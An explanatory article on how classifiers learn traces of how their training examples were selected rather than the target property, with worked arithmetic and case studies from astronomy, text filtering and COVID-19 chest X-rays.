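# Confounded training classes: when a classifier learns how its examples were selected instead of the property it is meant to detect

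## What a classifier is, and how its training examples are chosen

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as diseased and healthy, using a rule fitted to labelled examples. People build classifiers to detect a target property, such as a disease, a lie or a flaw in a photograph. The training classes are confounded when the examples in one class had to meet different conditions from those in the other, and those conditions left traces that reveal the class. The classifier can then score well without detecting the target property.

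A case from astronomy shows how easily this can arise. Hambly and Blair (2024), in *On the nature of apparent transient sources*, wanted to tell stars from flaws on photographic plates that the Palomar Observatory exposed in the 1950s. Their star class contained plate images that matched a star in the Gaia space telescope's catalogue, but only if the star's RUWE, a Gaia error statistic, was below 1.4. Their "spurious" class had no RUWE condition and contained images with nothing listed within 5 arcseconds in either Gaia or a modern galaxy catalogue. Villarroel, Solano and Marcy (2025), in *On the Image Profiles of Transients in the Palomar Sky Survey*, used a stricter RUWE cut to remove double stars and bad position measurements. If the stars that a RUWE cut removes also look a little untidy on the plate, the star class had too few untidy stars, and a classifier could score well by learning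 to recognise tidy images and calling everything else a flaw. The published scores therefore cannot show whether this one did.

### Features, labels and the held-out test set

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) describes the task as using objects of known class to build a rule that assigns other objects to classes from their measurements alone. These measurements are called features. Hambly and Blair used six for each plate image: brightness, area, elongation, its two position coordinates on the plate, and a statistic for how sharply the light falls off from the centre. The label is the class name attached to each example, which in their case was star, galaxy or spurious.

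Training searches for a rule whose answers agree with the labels. In this case the rule was a random forest, which combines the outputs of 128 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the area is above a certain value, and training picks the questions that best separate examples with different labels. The procedure contains no description of stars or photographic emulsion, so it can use any feature that separates the labels.

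A rule can also agree with its training labels by memorising them, so builders hold some examples back as a test set. Hambly and Blair trained on about 10,000 entries and tested on about 2,500. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises researchers to set the test examples aside at the start and use them once, at the end, since any information that leaks from them into training makes the score unreliable. These precautions guarantee that the test examples are new to the classifier, but they don't change where the examples came from, so a random fifth of the star class held back for testing has passed the same RUWE cut as the rest.

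The deployment pool is the unfiltered set of cases on which people will use the classifier. For one of the two Palomar plates, it contained about 80,000 images, including stars that would have failed the RUWE cut and nine vanished points of light that the project set out to explain. Standard theory assumes that training examples are drawn at random from the same distribution as future cases, but Hand suspects that this assumption is wrong more often than right.

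### How to score a classifier

Take an invented test set of 1,000 plate images, with "defect" as the positive class.

| | Classifier answers "defect" | Classifier answers "star" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled defect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Labelled star | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, which here is (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. A rule that answers "star" every time would get 90% and find no defects. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the shares of right answers within each class. Here it is the average of 80% and 90%, or 85%, while the rule that always answers "star" gets 50%.

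Recall is the share of the positives that the classifier finds, here 80 out of 100. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are right, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. Precision depends heavily on the mix of cases. With 500 defects and 500 stars, the same classifier would flag 400 defects and 50 stars, so its precision would be 89% even though the classifier had not improved. Hambly and Blair report a precision of 87% and a recall of 72% for the spurious class on one plate, after cutting their three classes to equal size. Their classifier put only about one in ten images in the full catalogue into that class, so its precision there would probably differ from 87%.

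Most classifiers give each case a score, and somebody then picks the threshold above which a case counts as positive. AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has only two possible scores and 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a defect and a star. The defect scores higher in 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs, the star scores higher in 20 × 90 = 1,800, and the remaining 23,400 are ties. Adding half the ties to the pairs where the defect scores higher gives an AUC of (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85. This equals the balanced accuracy, as it always does with only two possible scores, though usually not with more.

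The rows of the table are headed "labelled defect" and "labelled star" because these figures all measure agreement with the labels. They don't depend on how the classifier reached its answers.

### Selection rules and confounders

Researchers assemble most training classes from records that somebody kept for another purpose, and each record had to meet some conditions to be included. Any such condition is a selection rule, even if nobody wrote it down. Hand gives the example of a diagnostic rule built on the patients of one hospital. Age, money, and the severity of the illness all affect who seeks treatment there and who gets it. A bank that wants to predict default has a harder problem, because it can only see whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans.

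A stated selection rule can also impose unstated ones. By requiring a match in Gaia, Hambly and Blair in effect also required that a star on a 1950s plate still be in the sky some sixty years later. A real flash of light that lasted a second would fail that test and be classed as spurious. Villarroel and colleagues raise this objection and add that the spurious examples were not confirmed emulsion flaws.

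A confounder is an attribute that differs between the classes and helps to tell them apart, but is not the target property. Document length is one example. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines classifiers that pick out "high-quality" text for training language models, and reports that one of them had come to associate quality with shortness. A confounder can do harm only if the inputs reflect it, since a classifier that never sees length, or anything correlated with it, cannot use length. Inputs that reflect a selection rule are selection features.

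Hand points out that selection does not mislead a classifier if three conditions hold: selection depends only on a case's features x, x contains everything that predicts the class, and the model is flexible enough to express the true p(c|x), the probability that a case with features x belongs to class c. A bank that accepted applicants purely on income, and gave income to the classifier, might come close to meeting these conditions. Hand thinks it would be risky to assert that the last two hold. Even if they do, a one-sided filter, meaning a selection rule that applies to one class and not the other, violates the first. Whether a case has to pass the filter depends on its class, so passing it becomes evidence about the class.

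A confounder does not always ruin a classifier in use. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a skin lesion that worries them, and press coverage of one skin-cancer classifier reported that it treated rulers as a sign of malignancy. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, points out that this may do no harm if dermatologists keep measuring the lesions that worry them. The classifier would still be detecting a doctor's concern, so it would be of little help to someone photographing a mole at home.

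### Overfitting, wrong labels and unequal classes

Three other faults can produce a misleading score, and the remedies for them leave confounders in place.

Overfitting means that the rule fits accidents of the particular training examples, as when a network memorises fifty photographs and fails on the fifty-first. Testing on held-out examples reveals overfitting, but it does not reveal a confounder, because new examples from the same two classes share it. Hand argues that a model can describe the training distributions accurately, without overfitting, and still solve a different problem from the one that matters.

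Wrong labels are individual mistakes, such as a handwritten 7 filed as a 1, whereas in a confounded dataset every label may be correct. Lones, in The Gradient's *Why Doesn’t My Model Work?* (2024), puts the rate of wrong labels at a couple of percent in MNIST and CIFAR, two standard image collections. The two faults also have different effects. Suppose a share δ of each class carries the other class's label, whatever the features. Hand shows that an example whose true probability of being positive is p will then appear to have the probability (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p). With δ at 2%, a true 90% becomes 88.4%. Every probability moves a little towards one half but none crosses it, so a classifier with its threshold at one half gives the same answers as before, whereas a confounder can move cases across that threshold. Both faults can occur together when a rule defines a class and nobody inspects its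 members.

Unequal class sizes can inflate accuracy. Hand analysed 92,258 personal loans from a British bank, of which 8.86% went bad, so a rule predicting that no loan would go bad would be right 91% of the time. Using balanced accuracy or cutting the classes to equal size corrects for this. Hambly and Blair cut their classes to equal size, but this left the RUWE condition in place.

### The network that learned the weather

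People usually explain confounded classes with a story about tanks. *Detecting Tanks* (Kaufman, 2015) retells a version in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and got results no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the photographs of empty forest on sunny ones. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, and testing on the held-out half could not reveal this because the weather differed between the two classes there in the same way.

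The tank story is a very good illustration, but it probably never happened. Kaufman traced it to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend" and cite no source. A book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year repeats the passage almost word for word, without the word "legend". In both, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many other versions, in which the classifier picks up on the angle of the shadows, the trees, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The failure is discovered within hours in one version and at a live demonstration for the military in another. Nobody has come forward to say they worked on the project.

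The story may be based on a real event. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed it as his own in an email that a commenter posted in the LessWrong discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*. About half a century earlier, Fredkin wrote, a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles had shown how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The email does not mention anyone checking his suggestion.

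Research of this kind did exist. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, used a two-level statistical classifier to detect complex targets in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough on tanks for the Army to classify the final reports. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an earlier report from the same group describes a preprocessing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have answered Fredkin's question. The essay speculates that Fredkin heard a talk on this work and that his question turned into a finding over years of retelling. This is plausible, but no record shows that Fredkin attended that talk.

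Classifiers do make this mistake. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher quoted in the essay, had students photograph insect specimens in alcohol one species at a time, and the resulting classifier relied on bubbles in the alcohol. Even so, the essay argues that such failures are uncommon in modern practice and that the tank story exaggerates them. It cites a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a car detector trained on one image collection fell from 57% to 36% on another, which is a clear drop but far from total failure.

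Even large and varied collections still contain these traces. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), neural networks had to name which of three big web image collections a held-out picture came from. They were right 84.7% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) recounts how researchers have since run the same kind of test on many sorts of data, including 15 collections of brain scans. A high score on such a test shows only that the traces exist. They would help little in training a car detector on one of those collections, since they appear in pictures both with and without cars. But if all the positives come from one collection and all the negatives from another, a rule that recognises the collection fits the labels perfectly.

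## How a filter on one class becomes part of the decision rule

Most selection rules separate the classes less completely than drawing all the positives from one collection and all the negatives from another. A short calculation shows how much any selection rule adds to a classifier's decisions.

### The log-odds identity

In the deployment pool, before any selection, let p(x|positive) be the frequency of features x among positives and p(x|negative) their frequency among negatives. Let s₁(x) be the chance that a positive with features x enters the training set, and s₀(x) the chance that a negative with the same features does.

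Selection changes the make-up of each class. Among the selected positives, features x appear in proportion to p(x|positive) × s₁(x). Dividing by c₁, the share of all positives that are selected, makes these proportions sum to one. Bekker and Davis (2018) state this formula for the positive class in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, and the same reasoning gives p(x|negative) × s₀(x) / c₀ for the negatives.

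Now suppose the training set holds n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. The odds that a training example with features x is positive are the expected number of positives with those features divided by the expected number of negatives:

training odds = [n₁ × p(x|positive) × s₁(x) / c₁] / [n₀ × p(x|negative) × s₀(x) / c₀]

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

training log-odds = log[p(x|positive) / p(x|negative)] + log[s₁(x) / s₀(x)] + constant

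The constant is log[(n₁ × c₀) / (n₀ × c₁)], the same for every example. The first term is the evidence the features provide about the target property, while the second depends only on how people assembled the classes. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so a flexible classifier with plenty of examples will approximate the whole sum, and nothing in the labels separates the two terms.

Epidemiologists know this identity well. *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (Kundu, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) derives it for logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a disease as a weighted sum of patient attributes. Among selected patients, the log-odds equal the true log-odds plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two selection chances. *How to be fair?* (2024) gives the identity in odds rather than log-odds, for data in which selection depends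 on the label and a person's social group. Within each group, selection multiplies the true odds by that group's ratio.

Invented numbers for the Palomar plates can illustrate the second term. Suppose the RUWE cut removed 10% of the stars that look tidy on the plate and 70% of those that look untidy, while no cut applied to the flaws. With "flaw" as the positive class, s₁ is 1 for all images, and s₀ is 0.9 for tidy images and 0.3 for untidy ones. The cut multiplies the odds that an image is a flaw by s₁/s₀, which is 1.11 for tidy images and 3.33 for untidy ones. The odds for an untidy image, relative to those for a tidy one, are therefore three times what they would be without the cut.

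Hambly and Blair did not include RUWE among their classifier's six features, but omitting it does not prevent the filter from influencing the decision rule. Kundu and colleagues analyse such hidden attributes, which affect selection but are absent from the model. In that case, s₀(x) is an average over the hidden attribute among negatives with features x. It varies with x whenever the visible features are correlated with the hidden attribute in a way that affects selection.

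The second term does no harm when the ratio s₁/s₀ does not depend on x, because it then merges with the constant. The standard example is a case-control study in which researchers recruit nearly every patient with a disease and a small random fraction of healthy people. Everyone's log-odds shift by the same amount, so the order of the scores and the AUC do not change, and adjusting the threshold corrects the classifications. The ratio is also constant if researchers apply the same filter equally to both classes, because s₁ and s₀ then cancel even if they vary with x. The filter may leave few examples of some kinds in the training set, but it adds no evidence about their class.

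At the other extreme, if the features carry no information about the target property, p(x|positive) equals p(x|negative) for every x. The first term is then zero, and only the selection term and the constant remain. Any held-out score above chance comes from how people chose the examples.

### A filter that 60% of entries pass

Suppose 60% of the entries in a pool are clean, regardless of class. "Clean" can stand for any trait unrelated to the target, such as a complete record or a sharp image. The dataset's builder accepts all the negatives but only the clean positives. The classifier's only input is whether an entry is clean.

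On the held-out set, the rule "clean means positive" gets every positive right, since they are all clean. It gets only 40% of the negatives right, because the other 60% are also clean, so its balanced accuracy is 70%. In the deployment pool, the same rule gets 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The identity gives the same result. With equal class sizes, the constant is log(1 / 0.6). For a clean entry, s₁ and s₀ are both 1, so the odds of being positive are 1.67 to 1, a probability of 62.5%. This matches a direct count, since 100 training positives and 100 training negatives include 100 clean positives and 60 clean negatives, and 100 / 160 is 62.5%. For an unclean entry, s₁ is zero, so a classifier trained on these classes can assign it a zero probability of being positive. If the classes are equally common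 in the pool, the true probability is 50% for both clean and unclean entries.

A stricter filter on only the positive class produces a better held-out score. If a share q of the pool is clean, the rule "clean means positive" gets a held-out balanced accuracy of 1 − q/2, which is 55% when 90% of entries are clean and 95% when only 10% are. If the builder also requires the negatives to be unclean, the rule scores 100% for any q, but its balanced accuracy in the deployment pool is still 50%.

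Collecting more examples doesn't reveal the problem, because the selection term doesn't depend on the sample size. Chance variation would typically move the 70% by about one percentage point with 500 held-out examples in each class, and by about a tenth of a point with 50,000. Kundu and colleagues warn about this in health records, where large samples make the standard errors tiny but don't reduce the bias, so researchers become more confident in a wrong answer.

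Cross-validation doesn't reveal it either. The method divides the data into, say, ten parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. All ten parts have passed the same filters, so all ten tests would give about 70%. That agreement rules out a lucky split, but it doesn't show how the classifier will perform in the deployment pool. Reweighting can't repair this example, because *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) requires every kind of case to have had some chance of selection, and the unclean positives had none.

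Selection can distort a test score even if the classifier is sound. Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated a classifier with an AUC of 0.830 on randomly chosen test cases. Cook then drew 1,000 cases at a time and kept the 500 that ranked highest on a selection score, much as a tax authority audits the returns that a model flags. When Cook selected cases by the classifier's own score, its AUC fell to 0.719 because the remaining cases had similar scores. When Cook instead used a second, unrelated and equally predictive score, the AUC rose to 0.936. The two scores together almost determined the outcome in this simulation, so a case with a high second score was usually negative only if the classifier's score was very low, which made the remaining negatives easy to identify.

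### One rule for both classes can still be one-sided

Applying a single rule to every entry avoids this problem if the rule does not use the target property and the target property does not influence anything the rule depends on. Suppose instead that a hospital archive keeps any scan that shows a tumour or is sharp. If half of all scans show a tumour, half are sharp, and the two attributes are independent, the archive keeps 300 of 400 scans.

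| | Clean | Unclean |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 100 kept | 100 kept |
| No tumour | 100 kept | 100 discarded |

Every unclean scan left in the archive shows a tumour. The rule "unclean means tumour" correctly classifies 100 of the 200 tumour scans and all 100 healthy scans, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. On the original 400 scans, its balanced accuracy is 50%. The archive's rule is worded the same way for both classes but affects them differently, since s₁ is 1 for every scan, while s₀ is 1 for clean scans and 0 for unclean ones.

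This is selection on a common effect. Both attributes influence whether the archive keeps a scan, so they become associated among the scans it keeps. The classic case concerns hospital patients. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, recount Berkson's numerical examples, in which two diseases are independent in the population but associated among people in hospital. They measure association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of one attribute when the other is present divided by its odds when the other is absent, so that 1 means no association. Selection multiplies the true odds ratio by this factor:

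[P(selected | both) × P(selected | neither)] / [P(selected | only the first) × P(selected | only the second)]

In the archive, a scan with neither attribute has no chance of selection, so the factor is zero. Less absolute rules have weaker effects. If the selection chances are 0.8 for both attributes, 0.6 and 0.4 for one alone, and 0.1 for neither, the factor is 0.08 / 0.24, or one third, and two unrelated attributes would appear negatively associated. Chances of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in the same order, would not change the association, since the factor is 1. Each attribute then doubles the chance of selection regardless of the other, so s₁/s₀ does not depend on x.

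Builders seldom know these chances, but they may know enough to predict the direction of the error. Jiang and Ding prove that if both attributes make selection more likely, and having both adds no more than their separate effects combined, selection can lower the odds ratio between them but cannot raise it. They apply this to a study that found an odds ratio of 1.42 between sudden infant death and the mother's use of antibiotics in pregnancy. If the death and the antibiotic use each made a family more likely to enter the study, without reinforcing each other, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. Builders can use the same reasoning to predict whether a trait such as untidiness in a classifier's training set will count for or against the positive class.

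A selection rule can distort what a classifier learns even if the rule doesn't use the target. In the most complicated selection pattern that Kundu and colleagues examine, the disease affects a hidden attribute that in turn affects selection. Suppose a hospital keeps only the records of patients who came back for a second appointment. If illness makes older patients much more likely to come back but makes little difference to younger ones, then s₁/s₀ varies with age. Age will then help a classifier separate the classes, even if the disease is equally common at every age.

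### When the positives are the ones somebody labelled

In many projects, nobody has confirmed any negatives. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wanted to find proteins that belonged in TCDB, a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. No database lists the proteins that don't belong there, so their second class was 4,906 random records from SwissProt, a general protein database, that were not already in TCDB. Manual checking had shown that 348 of these were also positives.

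A classifier trained on labelled positives against unlabelled examples estimates the chance that an example has a label. Elkan and Noto convert this into the chance that the example is positive by assuming that the labelled positives are "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive has the same chance c of being labelled, whatever its features. The chance that an example has a label is then c times the chance that it is positive, so they divide the classifier's estimate by c. In a test on artificial data, they labelled 20% of the positives and estimated c at 0.1928, using only 20 labelled validation examples. Ranking examples doesn't require c, since dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

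The assumption is that s₁(x) is constant. If it varies, the classifier learns the chance of being positive multiplied by s₁(x), which can reverse the ranking. Suppose one kind of case has a 60% chance of being positive, but people label only 20% of its positives. Another kind has a 30% chance, and people label 80% of its positives. The chances of having a label are then 12% and 24%, so the classifier ranks the second kind higher even though it is less likely to be positive.

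Bekker and Davis report that most methods in this field rely on the assumption, and they give everyday cases where it fails. Whether someone clicks on an advertisement depends on where it appears on the page, and whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on money and symptoms, as in Hand's hospital example. They also describe a milder failure, in which people label the most obvious positives first. If the chance of a label always rises with the chance of being positive, the classifier's probabilities are wrong but it still ranks examples correctly.

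In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) tested how methods perform when they wrongly assume that positives are labelled at random. They added artificial attributes to eight datasets with known classes and made each positive's chance of being labelled, between 0.2 and 0.8, depend on those attributes. A method that modelled the labelling chances along with the classes ranked significantly better on AUC across the datasets than two methods that assumed random labelling. Treating every unlabelled example as negative also sometimes beat those two methods.

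However, the experimenters gave the successful method the list of attributes that governed the labelling. Some such information is necessary, because a group of cases with few labels may contain few positives or many that nobody labelled, and the data alone fit both explanations equally well. Similarly, the training data give only the sum of the identity's first two terms, and separating them requires outside knowledge of how people made the selection.

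*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls random labelling a standard assumption and builds on it. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) drops that assumption. It gives the example of customer ratings, where the most active customers are over-represented. These methods are also hard to test realistically. Wang, Wu and Li (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many of them choose their settings using a validation set with known negatives, which a real positive-unlabeled project would not have.

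### Why training favours the easier signal

The identity describes a classifier that has learned everything it can from the training data and weighs the target signal and the selection signal according to the evidence each provides. Real neural networks often rely far more on whichever signal is easier to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias. When the easier signal is only a proxy for the target, researchers call it a shortcut or a spurious feature.

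Traces of selection will often be easier for a classifier to learn than the property it is meant to detect. A filter tends to be a simple condition, such as a cut-off on one number or a choice of source, and its traces may appear throughout the input, as lighting does in a photograph. People usually build classifiers for properties that are hard to write down as a simple condition. Experiments on easy and hard signals are therefore relevant to confounded classes.

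In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data with features of controlled complexity. One cut-off on a simple feature separated the positives from the negatives, while on a complex feature the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four. Each example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly.

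After training, they replaced chosen features with random values and scored the networks again by the area under a precision-recall curve, where 0.5 meant guessing and 1 was perfect. Randomising the one simple feature brought the score down to 0.5, but randomising all the complex features left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were capable of using the complex features, since networks trained without the simple one reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples.

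The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs, every 0 to a car and every 1 to a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pairs perfectly, and randomly swapping the photographs didn't change their answers. Yet one of these networks told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can rely on a shortcut even when other features predict the label better. In another test, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, could predict it every time. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out examples. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not change this. On the earlier datasets, combining several independently trained networks didn't make them use the complex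 features either.

These results come from artificial data, and later work suggests that the extreme outcome is avoidable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and vehicles using a method based on how a network's weights evolve during training, and reports finding networks that do use the photographs. But the method deliberately searches for different solutions, and someone training a classifier in the ordinary way has no particular reason to do that.

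In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability), which earlier experiments often mixed together. They generated examples from a "core" feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most 90% of the time, and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its values. They then compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, so that sensible use of the shortcut would not count against the network.

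When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they did so even when that feature was the worse predictor. In one set of tests, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64-fold relative to the core feature. Deeper networks over-relied on it more than shallow ones did. Linear models showed little bias.

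In a theoretical analysis of a simplified network with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. Separation is the distance from a class's average to the dividing line, in standard deviations. If one feature has an accuracy of 90% and another 85%, their separations are 1.28 and 1.04. As a rough estimate, the weaker feature therefore dominates once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. In a linear network, amplification does not affect the balance between the features.

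Photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet-18, to tell water birds from land birds, using pictures in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive of the label, accuracy fell on birds shown against the wrong background, much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Making the birds larger or removing patches or colour from the background reduced the problem. A selection rule that affects the whole image, such as a choice of scanner, would have the same advantage as a large background.

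Predictivity and availability are partly linked in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a network learns the spurious feature faster in early training if βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ. βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. In the 60% example, cleanness agrees with the label in 70% of a balanced training set, so it would need to be roughly more than 2.5 times as strong as the target signal to be learned faster. If the negatives must be unclean, agreement is 100% and cleanness only needs to be stronger than the target signal.

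More data can reduce reliance on a shortcut only if the target rule predicts the labels better than the shortcut does, which may not be true in confounded classes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to specify each label given the rule's prediction. Suppose the target rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. It gives the shorter total description after 50,000 examples. If it saves nothing per example, its total description stays longer however much data is added.

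They tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. In the first set-up, colour was an easy but unreliable cue. With few examples the networks used colour, and with more they switched to the shape of the digit. In the second, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did but took many examples to learn, so with more data the networks shifted from shape to watermarks. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory treats the cues as strict alternatives, whereas the networks shifted gradually from one to another. It still implies that if a thorough one-sided filter leaves traces that predict the labels better than the target property does, a larger training set can make the classifier worse in use.

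Which signal a network relies on also depends on how it is trained. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that gave away which digit it was. They trained networks on these images with two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent learns the strongest signal first, while Muon learns all signals at about the same rate. When the pixel and the digit conflicted, the networks trained with gradient descent mostly followed the digit, and those trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. Making the pixel brighter gave Muon the advantage, because the pixel was then the strongest signal and gradient descent learned it first. Simplicity bias therefore protects the target signal when that signal is the stronger one. Dragutinović and colleagues could tell which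 cue a network was using only because they had made test images in which the pixel was missing or pointed to the wrong digit.

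## Where differences between the classes come from

Dragutinović and colleagues deliberately added the telltale pixel to their images. In ordinary projects, differences between the classes arise from practical decisions about where to find examples, how to clean them, and what to do when one class is scarce. Most of these differences have one of five causes: quality requirements on one class, different sources, different processing, artificial examples, and the omission of hard cases. Several of these can affect the same dataset.

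### Quality requirements on one class

Companies that train language models collect text from the web, much of it spam, menus and boilerplate. A common way to filter this text is to train a classifier to distinguish pages in a curated source, such as an encyclopaedia, from pages in a raw web crawl. The company then scores every page in the crawl with the classifier and keeps those with high scores. The classifier is meant to detect quality, but its training labels record only whether a page came from the curated source. Pages in that source also had to meet its requirements on topic, tone and layout, which did not apply to pages in the crawl.

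Selection can leave a strong trace. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 90% of the curated pages and 30% of the crawled pages are written formally, and that formal and informal pages in the crawl are equally likely to be good. Formal writing then multiplies a page's odds of being "high quality" by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and informal writing multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh. A formal page therefore gets 21 times the odds of an equally good informal page, entirely because of how the examples were selected.

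The raw crawl also contains good pages, so this is a positive-unlabelled problem like Elkan and Noto's proteins. The classifier would still rank pages by quality if the curated pages were a random sample of all good pages, but encyclopaedia pages are not. Which pages pass therefore depends on the choice of curated source, and a clear explanation on a hobbyist's forum may score below a dull encyclopaedia entry. The difference between the classes can also be as simple as length, which *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found was affecting one quality classifier. This is a problonly if the builder wants good text of every kind, rather than just more text like the encyclopaedia. In that case, people need to rate a sample of crawl pages without seeing the classifier's scores.

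Modern astronomical surveys look for new objects by subtracting an earlier image of the same patch of sky from a recent one. The resulting difference image contains anything new, along with many flaws left by the subtraction, and a "real-bogus" classifier has to separate the two. In *Machine Learning for Transient Recognition in Difference Imaging With Minimum Sampling Effort*, Mong, Ackley and colleagues (2020) report that fewer than 20 of the thousands of detections in a typical difference image from GOTO, a robotic telescope on La Palma, are real new objects. They therefore used ordinary stars from the unsubtracted images as their "real" class and everything detected in the difference images as their "bogus" class.

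They cleaned only the real class, dropping detections that the software had flagged as saturated, too close to a bright neighbour or cut off by the edge of the frame (about 10% of the sample). They also dropped very bright objects and objects of unusual width. The bogus class kept all 680,775 of its detections. In the notation of the log-odds identity, s₁ is zero for a flagged image, so a classifier can learn that saturation or a bright neighbour always means "bogus". It might then reject a real new object that appears beside a bright star.

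Mong and colleagues expected such objects to be safe. Their random forest took squares of 21 by 21 pixels as input, and a measure of each pixel's importance suggested that it used little outside the central 7 by 7. But when they trained a classifier on only the central 7 by 7, the share of objects it missed rose from about 5% to about 10%, while one trained on a 15 by 15 square did no worse than the original. The classifier evidently does use information from the pixels surrounding the central 7 by 7. A direct test of their expectation would need new objects beside bright stars.

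### Different sources and equipment

In 2020 several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noted in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of these networks had been trained on positives and negatives from separate collections. They built a dataset the same way, with 408 positive X-rays gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital.

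DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, which they expected to be cleaner. Both of its collections came from the Valencia region of Spain and had been published by the same research team, though they covered different periods and one drew on more hospitals. Despite the shared region and research team, networks trained on this dataset transferred no better than networks trained on the first. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on the second dataset, losing 47% of their margin over guessing (an AUC of 0.5). Networks trained on the second had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on the first dataset, losing 60% of that margin.

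In the Spanish dataset, the positives and negatives differed in the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and hospitals tend to use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room. Front-to-back views made up 58.1% of the positives and 4.7% of the negatives. The rule "front-to-back means COVID-19" would therefore have a balanced accuracy of (58.1 + 95.3) / 2, or about 77%, without using any information about the lungs. In the first dataset, 26% of the positives and 40% of the negatives were front-to-back views, so the same rule would do worse than guessing. This may be part of the reason the networks trained on the Spanish data transferred so badly.

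To see what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the edges of the image and the small letters that radiographers place beside the patient to mark left and right, which differed in style between the collections. A map alone can't prove that a network relies on a feature, so the researchers also edited the images. In one negative X-ray, the network's log-odds of COVID-19 were −13.86, or about one chance in a million. After they replaced its marker with one from a positive X-ray, the log-odds rose to −0.01, or almost even. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the odds several hundredfold but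 left the probability below 1%.

These edits involve only a handful of images, but other results support the same reading. Simpler networks had the same gap between held-out and outside scores, so excess capacity doesn't explain it. The researchers also trained a different kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, and also added and removed markers. The data therefore contained both signals, and the classifiers could have learned either.

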